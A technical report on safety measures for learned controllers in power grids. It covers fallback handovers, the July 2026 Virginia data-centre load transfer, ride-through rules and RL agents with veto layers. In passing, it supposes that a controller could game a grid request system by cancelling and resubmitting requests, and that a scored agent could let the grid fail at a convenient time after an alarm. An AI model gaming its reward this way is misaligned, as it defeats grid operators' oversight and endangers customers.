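A confident error happens when all the critics are wrong in the same way. They learn from the same data, so they can all misjudge situations the data doesn't cover. If every critic predicts a reward of −10, the uncertainty score is zero even if the true reward is −1,000. Zhang adds a training term that pushes the critics' predictions apart, which makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

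Using both triggers covers more of these problems. An uncertainty test can choose which program is in control, and a safety layer can then check that program's commands. In the home test, the safety layer had to correct the fixed rules more often than the reinforcement learning program, which supports applying the layer to the fallback controller as well.

### Needless handovers and handing control back

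A low miss rate means more handovers in harmless conditions. Suppose 1 per cent of the hours in a year, about 88, are critical, and the trigger catches 95 per cent of them, or 83. If it also responds in 6 per cent of the other 8,672 hours, close to the rate for familiar episodes in Zhang's tests, it causes about 520 needless handovers, roughly six out of every seven it makes.

The cost of needless handovers depends on how good the fallback controller is. If it costs €2 an hour more to run than the learned controller, needless handovers cost €1,040 a year, and the trigger is worth having if each critical hour it catches saves more than about €12.50. In the home test, the fixed rules were cheaper than the reinforcement learning program, so handing over to them would have saved money. The case for the learned controller there rested on future improvement, but frequent handovers give it less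 experience to learn from.

A more sophisticated fallback controller may perform better after a handover, but it can fail in more ways. In the home test, a gap in the measurements put the solar data in the wrong order, so model predictive control planned for sunshine at midnight. The fixed rules and the decision tree had no comparable faults. Zhang's optimiser depends on a full network model and current readings, so it needs its own testing before anyone relies on it in an emergency.

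Control also has to return to the learned controller. Zhang uses the same threshold in both directions and checks it at every step. If the threshold is 10 and the hourly scores are 9.8, 10.3, 9.9 and 10.1, control switches every hour. The two programs may use different transformer tap and capacitor settings, so each change can wear the switches and disturb the voltage. Jin and colleagues describe a similar problem with shields, which can make a system oscillate at the edge of its safe set when they step in at the last moment.

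A gap between thresholds keeps a microgrid's connection switch from flipping back and forth, and it would help here too. The fallback controller might take over when the uncertainty score reaches 10 and hand back control only after the score has stayed below 7 for three hours. The learned controller should then start from the equipment's present settings and change them gradually. Its next command also has to pass the test for a safe action before the handback, because a low uncertainty score doesn't show that the command is safe.

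### A rule that limits how often control goes back

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a rule that makes it progressively harder for a learned policy to regain control. The rule requires a fallback controller known to bring the system to a goal and keep it there. It needs no model of the equipment, so it applies more widely than the home safety layer.

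At each step, the wrapper compares a critic's estimate of future reward with the highest estimate it has accepted so far. If the new estimate is higher by at least a set amount ν, the learned policy acts and the new estimate replaces the old one. If not, the learned policy may still act, with a probability that shrinks over time. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. By default, the fallback controller also takes over once the system reaches the goal.

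If the estimates start at −10 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 0.5, the record can rise at most 20 times. If the chance of a random turn starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, the expected number of random turns is at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. So the learned policy eventually takes its last turn, and the fallback controller then runs alone and brings the system to the goal, as it would have done without the learned policy.

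One of four simulated tasks was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. The fallback controller always succeeded, with an average reward of −763. The best-trained learned policy averaged −625 but succeeded in only 92 per cent of trials. One setting of the wrapper averaged −411 and always succeeded. In a robot task, however, the robot ended at the goal in only 6 per cent of trials under a setting that relied heavily on the learned policy. The fallback controller alone always reached the goal. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the trials stopped after 1,000 steps.

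The larger problem for a power system is that the wrapper, as Malaniya and colleagues say, doesn't detect or prevent breaches of limits on the way to the goal. A household voltage that peaked at 300 V before settling at 230 V would satisfy the guarantee and could destroy appliances. A grid also runs indefinitely, so the rule would eventually leave the fallback controller permanently in charge. An operator could restart the count every morning to give the learned policy new turns, but the proof relies on those turns eventually stopping.

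## The data centres in Virginia that all switched to backup power

Switching power sources can suit one site but endanger the grid when many sites do it at once. On the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid to their own batteries and generators within two minutes. A fault on a single 230 kV line triggered the switch, and the grid's protection cleared the fault correctly.

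The data centres switched to backup power because of fixed protective logic, not a learned controller. This logic measures the incoming voltage and transfers a site to backup power when the voltage leaves a set range or dips too often. Learned controllers could cause the same kind of event if thousands of them responded the same way to the same reading.

### From one loose conductor to 3,800 MW

The line belongs to Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, and is part of the grid that PJM operates across 13 states and the District of Columbia. Wharton (2026) presented the two companies' preliminary findings two weeks after the event in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. At 7:56 one of a pair of conductors pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment cleared the resulting short circuit within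 two or three cycles of the 60 Hz supply (33 to 50 milliseconds).

Many faults on overhead lines, such as lightning flashovers, are brief, so breakers usually try to reconnect the line automatically. This fault was permanent, so each attempt restored the short circuit for a few hundredths of a second and pulled the voltage down again.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line opens, recloses at once and trips again |
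| 7:56:25 | The breaker at one end recloses and opens |
| 7:56:30 | The breaker at the other end recloses and opens |
| 7:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end recloses once more, then locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |
| 7:57:40 to 7:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect, which lowers the voltage |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two shunt reactors connect, which lowers it further |

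Demand in Dominion's zone fell by 22 per cent, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW. The surplus power flowed to neighbouring grids, and PJM's net exports rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in half a minute. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America. Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million power-quality sensors, recorded anomalies throughout the interconnection.

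PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within the permitted limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. One power station near the data centres absorbed 266 Mvar of reactive power to hold the voltage down. The data centres moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

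### Why reports differed on the size

Early reports put the loss at about 3,000 MW, which matches the first wave of 2,970 MW. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives the 3,000 MW figure, and Owens recalls in an opinion piece that PJM first reported more than 3 GW, or about 3 per cent of demand. By 31 July Wharton was giving a figure of about 3,800 MW, which would include the second wave.

This is the most likely explanation, but the numbers don't quite match. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, while PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW and demand in Dominion's zone fell by 3,869 MW. Some load may have come back between the waves, or demand elsewhere may have risen as the morning went on. The timelines also differ, since PJM's demand had already dropped to 96,205 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's list. So 3,800 MW is a good estimate of the total, but the size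 and timing of each wave are less certain.

### Three dips in a minute

About 1,500 MW of data centre load had left the grid in the same area on 10 July 2024, and a similar amount on 17 February 2025. The 2024 event is better understood, thanks to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids.

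In 2024 a failed lightning arrestor caused a permanent fault on another 230 kV line. Its breakers also tried to reconnect it, and the voltage dipped six times, first when the fault began and then about 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds later. Voltage on the faulted phase fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of nominal. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the six together lasted about a third of a second.

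NERC asked the data centres' owners why their load had left. Every site had an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over instantly when the grid voltage dips, but the designs behaved differently afterwards:

- A battery UPS normally hands the load back as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid sees only a brief drop in demand.
- A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to return the load to the grid by hand.
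- Some sites also count dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it.

Most of the loss was due to the counters. About 1,260 MW of load switched to backup power at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed on it for hours. Bauer (2025), presenting the case for NERC, called this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. Dominion's breakers and the data centres' counters each worked as designed, but nobody had checked the reclosing schedule against the counters.

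The 2026 timeline looks very similar. The third dip again came 16 seconds after the first, and Dominion recorded the first wave eight seconds later. Wharton says only that voltage ride-through performance probably caused the transfer, so the counters are a plausible but unconfirmed cause. PJM and Dominion attribute the second wave to high voltage after the first, but it also came ten seconds after the last attempt to reclose the line, so further dips may have contributed.

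One partial remedy is to change the reclosing schedule. If the first delayed attempt in 2024 had come after 61 seconds instead of 16, a counter set to three dips in a minute would not have reached three at that point. Later attempts would also need spacing out. But a line whose fault clears within seconds would then stay out of service for longer, leaving the grid weaker in the meantime.

### Why losing demand is dangerous

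A sudden surplus of power is dangerous to a grid, as a shortage is. Operators have less practice with surpluses because they have historically planned for the loss of large generators. In an N-1 study, the loss of one 230 kV line is an ordinary event, but when this happened in July 2026, the grid also lost 3,800 MW of demand.

The surplus speeds up the rotors, so frequency rises at the rate given by the same formula as for a shortage. In the Eastern Interconnection the effect was small. By simple proportion, it would take a loss of around 50,000 MW to reach 61.2 Hz, the top of the range in which PJM wants data centres to run continuously. A smaller grid has much less room. Suppose one the size of Britain's, with 120,000 MW·s stored in its rotors, lost 3,800 MW of demand:

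3,800 × 50 / (2 × 120,000) = 0.79 Hz per second

Without correction, frequency would pass 50.5 Hz in about 0.6 seconds. If generators then disconnected to protect themselves, the surplus could turn into a shortage.

Voltage is the more pressing danger in Virginia, because it rises most near the sites that leave. Lightly loaded lines push it up, as they did in Spain, and so do capacitors that were connected to support it under heavy load. The second wave shows how this can feed on itself. It was 37 per cent as large as the first. If every wave had set off another in the same proportion r, the total would have been

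2,970 / (1 − r) = 2,970 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 4,700 MW

This is only an illustration, because the real ratio changes as sites leave and equipment responds. But it shows the danger of a ratio close to 1, where the total would keep growing until no sites were left to switch. In Virginia, the capacitor banks and nearby generators brought the voltage down before a third wave could start.

The return of the load is also risky, because once operators have turned generators down, a sudden return of 3,800 MW affects the grid much like the loss of several large power stations.

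### A sound decision at each site

A hypothetical data centre with a demand of 60 MW would spend $5,000 on fuel and wear by running on its generators for a morning. Staying connected to the grid after three dips would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage costing $20 million, an expected loss of $20,000. Switching is therefore the better choice for the owner, whatever the other sites do. If the owners of 60 such sites all switch, the grid loses 3,600 MW of demand.

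Grid operators can usually rely on customers not acting together. If each of the 60 sites had its own reasons to switch, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given hour, the expected loss would be three sites, or 180 MW. The standard deviation would be

60 MW × √(60 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 101 MW

so losing even 500 MW in one hour would be rare. A voltage dip removes this protection because every site nearby measures it at the same time. Sites with the same threshold then switch together, however reliable each one is.

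A learned controller trained at a single site would also fail to account for its effect on the grid. Its reward covers only that site's bill and outages, and its simulator normally assumes that its actions don't change the grid's voltage or frequency. Identical copies at many sites could be worse than the present mix of equipment, because they would all respond the same way to prices and forecasts as well as to faults, a problem that testing one copy would not reveal.

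### When 5,000 microgrids draw power at once

The reverse case starts with microgrids that are running on their own batteries. Suppose 5,000 of them in Britain use the same controller, which has learned to wait for a cheap tariff that begins at half past midnight. If each then starts to draw 300 kW, the national grid has to find

5,000 × 0.3 MW = 1,500 MW

Britain's transmission standard, the Security and Quality of Supply Standard, defines a normal sudden loss of supply as up to 1,320 MW and a rare one as up to 1,800 MW. After a rare loss, frequency must not stay below 49.5 Hz for more than 60 seconds. The microgrids' demand therefore exceeds the largest normal loss and is 83 per cent of the largest rare one.

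The operator doesn't always hold enough fast reserve to cover a loss of 1,800 MW, because it buys only what it needs for the largest loss that could happen at the time. On 9 August 2019 it had enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW when, after a lightning strike, a wind farm, a gas-fired station and many small generators disconnected. The losses reached almost 1,900 MW, frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding cut off about a million customers.

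An operator who sets the reserve to cover the loss of the largest power station or undersea cable would not account for 5,000 microgrids drawing on the grid at once. With 120,000 MW·s of kinetic energy stored in the rotors, their 1,500 MW of demand would make frequency fall at 0.31 Hz per second and reach 49.5 Hz in 1.6 seconds unless reserves responded. If the microgrids were reacting to a fault that had already removed a 1,000 MW power station, the total shortfall would be 2,500 MW, well beyond what the standard covers.

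### Delays, ramps and limits

British law already deals with a version of this problem. Under the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, new private chargers come set to avoid the weekday peaks, one of which ends at 10 p.m. This setting alone would tend to make thousands of cars start charging at 10 p.m., so the regulations also require each charger to wait for a random time, by default up to 600 seconds, before it starts charging or changes its rate. The maximum can be raised remotely to 1,800 seconds, and the owner can override the delay.

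With the 600-second delay, the 5,000 microgrids would add demand at an average rate of

1,500 MW / 600 s = 2.5 MW per second

About eight sites would start each second, give or take three, so demand would rise smoothly. Generators and ordinary reserves can follow an increase of 150 MW a minute far more easily than a jump of 1,500 MW. But the delay doesn't reduce the final demand, so the operator still has to supply all 1,500 MW within ten minutes.

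A ramp limit, under which each site starts importing immediately but raises its import by no more than 30 kW a minute, gives much the same result. The operator can also send each site a temporary import limit. The table compares these measures, assuming that each microgrid's battery covers whatever the grid does not yet supply.

| Measure | New demand after 10 seconds | New demand after 10 minutes | Battery energy per site in 10 minutes |
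|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 MW | 1,500 MW | 0 |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | About 25 MW | 1,500 MW | 25 kWh on average, 50 kWh at most |
| Ramp of 30 kW a minute | 25 MW | 1,500 MW | 25 kWh |
| Import limit of 200 kW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 17 kWh |

The ramp is fairer, since no site has to wait the full ten minutes without any grid power, but it needs equipment that can raise its import gradually. A random delay works even with a simple switch. An import limit is the only measure that reduces total import, but it doesn't make the first step more gradual. It also depends on communications, and lifting it everywhere at once would create another step. A combination would work best, with a safe default limit for sites that lose contact with the operator.

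The operator can stagger the return of load that has left the grid, such as a data centre on its generators, by calling sites back in groups. Returning 3,800 MW evenly over 30 minutes would add about 127 MW a minute, and the operator can pause if the voltage starts to fall. NERC's review recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on ramp rates for reconnection.

These measures belong outside the learned controller. If the reward favours a quick connection and the controller can cancel a request, training may teach it to cancel and resubmit requests until it gets a short delay. The random numbers also have to differ between sites. If every device restarts its random number generator from the same value after a power cut, all 5,000 will get the same delay.

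### Rules that keep sites connected

Delaying the switch to backup power doesn't help during a voltage dip, because servers need power within milliseconds. Ride-through solves this by having the UPS support the servers during the dip. The site stays connected to the grid and resumes drawing power from it immediately afterwards.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) covers data centres and similar sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. The September draft sets these minimum times:

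| Voltage, as a share of nominal | How long the site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

Every dip in the 2024 event would have fallen well within these times. The draft also bars sites from switching to backup just because they have counted a certain number of dips. If equipment limits make a counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips or swells in 90 seconds, which is just enough for the 2024 sequence.

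A site may draw less power during a voltage dip. At 70 per cent voltage, a 100 MW data centre could fall to 70 MW, but it would have to return to at least 90 MW within two seconds of the voltage recovering. This quick return is safe because the grid generators are still running at their earlier output. After the site has spent 20 minutes on diesel, they are no longer at that output, so the site should return gradually.

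The draft rule lets cooling equipment disconnect when voltage is below 35 per cent, and the site doesn't have to count that load in its recovery. This leaves a sizeable gap, because some of the 2024 dips were that deep. If cooling had made up a fifth of the 1,500 MW, about 300 MW could have disconnected without breaking the rule.

Texas acted earlier with a rule, NOGRR282, which its utility commission approved in July 2026. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares it with other rules. Texas also requires sites to recover to 90 per cent of their earlier demand, generally within two seconds, but full enforcement for voltages between 50 and 80 per cent starts after 1 January 2028. The rule exempts sites that were operating or had approval to energise by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed connection agreements before then. PJM's draft would include existing sites,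 giving them until November 2027 or a year after they begin operating, whichever is later. PJM could require a site that contributes to voltage collapse or a cascade to comply within 90 days.

Utilities within PJM have their own rules. Dominion asks large electronic loads to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds, while AEP asks them to ride through at least two consecutive voltage excursions. A counter that switches a data centre to backup power at the third dip would meet AEP's requirement but could still cause a repeat of the 2024 event.

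### The case for switching early

Data centre operators have good reasons to be cautious about voltage dips. Under the ITIC curve, an industry guideline for computer power supplies, equipment only has to survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds. The 2024 dips were two to three times as long, though the voltage did not fall to zero. Cooling systems are also sensitive to voltage, and servers can't run for long without cooling. Batteries usually have to last only until a generator starts, so after several dips an operator may prefer to start the generators while the batteries are still full.

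The last reason depends heavily on how quickly the UPS returns load to the grid. Suppose a 3 MW unit has a five-minute battery, which stores 250 kWh. Supplying the load only during the six dips of 2024 would take about 0.3 kWh. If the unit waited 15 seconds after each dip before returning the load, six separate dips could use 75 kWh, or 30 per cent of the battery. A faster return would remove much of the need for a counter.

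Retrofitting is the most serious objection to mandatory ride-through. Changing protection settings or replacing a UPS in a working data centre can itself cause an outage. Much of a site's behaviour also depends on controls supplied by equipment makers, so the owner may not know how the whole site will respond until someone tests it. PJM acknowledges part of this problem in its draft, saying it is exploring extensions to the deadlines.

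Another question is who should bear the burden. A data centre that rides through a dip accepts some risk to its own equipment for the benefit of other customers, while the grid company could reduce the number of dips by changing its reclosing schedule. But the grid company cannot prevent every fault, and a site that disconnects during a correctly cleared fault puts everyone else at risk. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". His colleague David Souder argued for setting the requirements before a site connects, when design changes are also likely to be cheaper.

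The Texas exemptions avoid most of the retrofit cost, but they leave existing sites free to switch to backup power as before. PJM's approach does more for today's grid. It would need tests of the installed equipment as well as written settings, since many Spanish plants disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand.

### NERC's alert and the new standards

In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels, on computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The alert lists actions that NERC considers essential and requires recipients to report on their response. Data centres were not registered with NERC, so the alert could reach them only through the grid companies that serve them.

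On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, ordered NERC to write binding ones. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order, cites the alert and NERC's review of the 2024 event. NERC had until 31 December to file the first standards, along with changes to its rules of procedure, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026).

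NERC (2026) put out drafts for comment that included three new standards. CLO-001-1 covers connection, studies and modelling data, CLO-002-1 covers operating data and communications, and CLO-003-1 covers protection coordination and the recording of disturbances. In *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, Walton (2026) reported in October that the first standards had passed their final ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reported that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

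The first phase sets no minimum for voltage or frequency ride-through. Better models and records should help operators predict how much load a fault will remove, but a site could meet the data requirements and still disconnect from the grid at the third dip. NERC expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027, and a working group's draft paper recommends the Texas rule as the baseline. FERC also wants a plan for further standards by 31 March 2027. PJM (2026) says it filed its own proposal on 16 November. If FERC approves it, the proposal could take effect sooner in PJM's region. PJM also plans to develop ramp rates for these loads in early 2027.

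NERC's standards apply to sites of 50 MW or more, and PJM's would too. That threshold covers the large data centres in Virginia but not the 5,000 microgrids in the reverse case. Each microgrid draws only 300 kW, but together they would add 1,500 MW of load.

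## Learning agents that reroute power on a transmission grid

The company that runs a transmission grid can change the route that power takes by opening and closing switches in its substations, which engineers call topology control. This costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch, the usual remedy for an overloaded line, means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. In Germany, much of the wind power is in the north and much of the demand is in the west and south. Managing the resulting congestion cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

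### Splitting a substation

Lines, generators and loads meet at a substation on heavy conductors called busbars. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as a single junction, and the power divides among the outgoing lines according to their reactance.

Suppose two wind farms feed 110 and 90 MW into one substation, and two lines run from there to the same city. Each line is rated for 120 MW, but line B has three times the reactance of line A. With the coupler closed, line A takes three quarters of the power:

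line A = 200 × 3/4 = 150 MW

line B = 200 × 1/4 = 50 MW

Line A is 30 MW over its rating, while line B carries less than half of its rating. The operator can open the coupler so that the larger wind farm shares a busbar with line A and the smaller one shares a busbar with line B. The lines then carry 110 and 90 MW, so neither is overloaded, and no generator has changed its output.

However, each wind farm now depends on a single line. Westerbeck and colleagues' search program discards any arrangement in which one failure would cut off part of the grid, so it would reject this split. Larger substations have enough lines for each busbar to keep several. Operators can also disconnect a line, which helps if that line was feeding power into the bottleneck. But every split or disconnection leaves fewer routes for power and moves the grid away from the fully connected state that operators know best.

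### Too many combinations

If n lines, generators and loads meet at a substation, there are up to 2^(n−1) ways to divide them between two busbars, which is 32 ways for six connections and 524,288 for twenty. These numbers multiply across substations. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) reports 1.46 × 10^15 possible actions for a test grid with only 14 substations. On one real European grid, Westerbeck and colleagues found 168,596 usable rearrangements of single substations and 318 lines and transformers that could be disconnected. About 10^19 plans combine three rearrangements with two disconnections, and checking them all at 50,000 a second would take millions of years.

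Planners in Germany typically have about 45 minutes to do this by hand, and planners in Belgium aim for less than 30. They rely on experience, but the best arrangement changes with the weather. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) compares four arrangements of the same busbars on a test grid. One was cheapest when demand was high and wind was low, and another was cheapest when demand was low.

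Conventional optimisation can find good plans, but often slowly. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a test of an optimisation program on data from German grid operators for 71 past days. The program reduced simulated redispatch by about 7 per cent, but optimising a typical hour of grid operation took about 34 minutes of processor time. The developers have since made it faster. A learned agent can propose an action almost immediately, but the proposal may be poor in an unfamiliar situation, so most designs add a check.

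### Learning to Run a Power Network

Much of the research on these agents uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, and builds on a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, which had 100 participants. The competition agents are old now, but the 2026 study described below still uses Grid2Op and one of the competition grids.

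Each step represents five minutes. The agent receives the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every node, and how long any line has been out of service. It can do nothing, switch a line, rearrange a substation or change the output of generators, which costs more than switching. Grid2Op then calculates the power flows for the next step. In 2021 the agent had more than 70,000 separate actions to choose from, plus 20 continuous settings for generators.

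A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects automatically, which may start a cascade. The agent can rearrange only one substation per step and then cannot change that equipment again for about 15 minutes. A separate program, called the opponent, disconnects a line about once a day, at times the agent cannot predict, and keeps it out of service for two to eight hours. It picks heavily loaded lines more often. The run ends in blackout as soon as any customer loses supply.

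The final test covered 24 simulated weeks. The overall score combined two parts:

score = 0.7 × operating cost score + 0.3 × alarm score

The winning agent scored 59.80 for cost and 51.94 for alarms, or about 57.4 overall.

The two best agents both combined learning with simulation. The winner used a neural network to estimate how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines, and searched through sequences of up to four actions. It then tested the most promising sequences in the simulator before acting. The runner-up used rules and simulation to pick from a prepared list of effective actions. Both agents drew on actions that the winner of an earlier competition had learned. Each agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and had a blackout in the other eight.

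### Warning the operator before a failure

The alarm score was new in 2021. Marot and colleagues expected people to remain in charge of real grids, so they had each agent warn the operator when the agent was likely to fail. Each alarm had to identify which of three areas of the grid the trouble would start in. It also used one unit of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited time. The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so an agent could not raise alarms constantly.

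An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give the operator time to study the problem. If m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, the published formula is

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An agent scored 100 if it avoided a blackout and lost 200 points if it failed without a valid alarm.

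The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight. The individual scores don't match the published formula, but they do if its fraction is squared. If so, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, while random guesses would have been right about three times. Marot and colleagues also concluded that the agents did not predict precisely enough where or when a failure would occur.

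Most of the missed alarms came about ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. An agent cannot foresee a random outage, but it can warn that the grid would not survive one. Marot and colleagues tried this with two simple agents, a passive one that did nothing to the grid and an active one that used simulation to choose corrective actions. A rule that raised an alarm when lines were both disconnected and overloaded gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. When the rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, the numbers rose to 21 and 13.

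The gap between the two agents is a problem for anyone who wants a capable agent that also gives reliable warnings. The active agent solved the easy problems, so its remaining failures were harder to predict. It also used up its attention budget on alarms for problems it then solved.

The scoring could also have encouraged an agent to let the grid fail at a convenient moment after an alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the winners' failures and found no sign of it.

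### The 2026 runtime safety layer

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, puts a fixed safety check between a learned agent and a simulated grid. The study is a preprint by a single author, released in April 2026. According to its appendix, the program repeats this loop at every step:

1. The learned policy reads the line loadings, the output of generators, the demand and the layout of the grid.
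2. It gives each available action a probability and proposes one. The only actions are to do nothing or to disconnect a single line.
3. A simulator calculates how heavily each line would be loaded one step later if the grid took that action.
4. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, the safety layer vetoes the action.
5. The program carries out an approved action and replaces a vetoed one with "do nothing".

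If ρ is the loading of a line as a share of its limit, s the present state, a the proposed action and f(s, a) the predicted next state, the layer vetoes the action when

max ρ(f(s, a)) > 0.98

In the main text's description of step 5, the safety layer instead searches for a safe action that makes as few changes to the proposal as possible. This difference matters because "do nothing" may itself lead to an overload.

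Malik trained the agents on a 14-bus grid and compared several versions. In the stress test, each run began with a line outage on the same grid. The second test used a larger grid that was not used in training. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, and the figures are averages.

| Version | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small grid with a line outage* | | | |
| Learning only | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
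| Learning with safety layer | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical agent with safety layer | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| *Larger, unseen grid* | | | |
| Learning only | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Safety layer without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical agent without safety layer | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchical agent with safety layer | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The stress test is the better evidence for the safety layer, because adding the layer to the ordinary learned agent more than tripled survival there. The layer was much less useful without a good policy. In a separate test on the small grid without forced outages, random actions with the layer lasted 102 steps, learning alone lasted 164, and learning with the layer lasted 188.

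The transfer test doesn't show that the hierarchy or the safety layer was needed, because all four versions survived to the end. The full design's peak loading was only one percentage point lower than that of the agent with neither. The test was also short. At five minutes a step, its 200 steps cover less than 17 hours, while the 2021 competition used week-long scenarios of 2,016 steps. Malik also doesn't explain how a neural network with one output for each line on the small grid could control a grid with more lines.

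It is also unclear what the hierarchy adds. In the appendix, the upper level is the learned policy and the lower level is the safety check. An agent with the hierarchy but no safety layer would then be an ordinary learned agent, yet Malik reports different results for the two. Malik also describes the version with only the safety layer inconsistently, sometimes as taking random actions and sometimes as following a learned policy. The text still contains an instruction to replace two figures, so nobody seems to have edited it closely.

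The hierarchical agent triggered only one veto in every four runs of the stress test. It may have learned to disconnect the right lines, but an agent that had learned to leave the grid alone would also trigger few vetoes. A comparison with an agent that never acts would have helped most to distinguish the two.

### Limits of a one-step check

In the stress test, the ordinary learned agent had an average peak loading of 114 per cent with the safety layer switched on. The layer can only veto actions, so it cannot remove an overload that already exists. This result contradicts Malik's description of safety as a "runtime invariant", meaning a property that always holds while the system runs.

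The check also doesn't account for the next failure, because it covers only line loadings after the proposed action. If the action left each of the three parallel 100 MW lines in the earlier example carrying 97 MW, the layer would allow it. Losing one line would then put about 145 MW on each of the other two, which breaks the N-1 rule. Westerbeck and colleagues' program does test for further failures. On the larger of their two grids, it scores each plan by the overloads that would follow the worst of 752 possible outages.

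A one-step check in Grid2Op looks only five minutes ahead, but an agent has to wait about 15 minutes before it can change the same equipment again. Suppose an action would bring a line to 97 per cent of its limit after five minutes, and rising demand adds four percentage points every five minutes. The action passes the check, but the line is overloaded at 101 per cent after ten minutes and reaches 105 per cent after fifteen, when the agent can first reverse its decision. A check that covered at least the waiting time would catch this if the demand forecast was good.

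In Malik's tests, the safety layer's model was also unusually accurate, because Grid2Op both made the predictions and simulated the results. A real operator would have to predict the behaviour of equipment that may not match its documentation, like the Spanish plants that disconnected at the wrong voltage. The need for speed makes accurate prediction harder. Westerbeck and colleagues search quickly with a simplified power-flow model, then recheck the results with a full model because the simplified one is not accurate enough to guarantee security.

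Even a full power-flow calculation describes only the settled grid, not the swings in voltage and frequency during the first seconds after a switch opens or a power station trips. The Iberian collapse took less than 90 seconds, which is under a third of one Grid2Op step. An agent could therefore do well on this benchmark without encountering that kind of event.

Using "do nothing" as the default is a problem of its own, because an overloaded grid often needs someone to act. Peter and Korkali removed between one and five lines from a 14-substation grid, raised demand by 25 per cent and let an opponent keep disconnecting lines. With no agent, the grid survived for the following number of steps, out of 100:

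| Lines lost at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps survived | 70.2 | 37.5 | 15.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Their learned agent survived at least 95 steps in every case. Oddly, it lasted slightly longer after five initial failures than after one, so its results need checking. The decline without an agent is easier to believe. A safer version of Malik's loop would also simulate doing nothing. If doing nothing failed the check, the program could try a short list of emergency actions while alerting the operator.

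### When many companies adopt AI

These studies put a single agent in charge of the whole grid. On a real grid, many companies make decisions at once, and each can adopt AI at its own pace. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, simulates what happens as more companies adopt AI.

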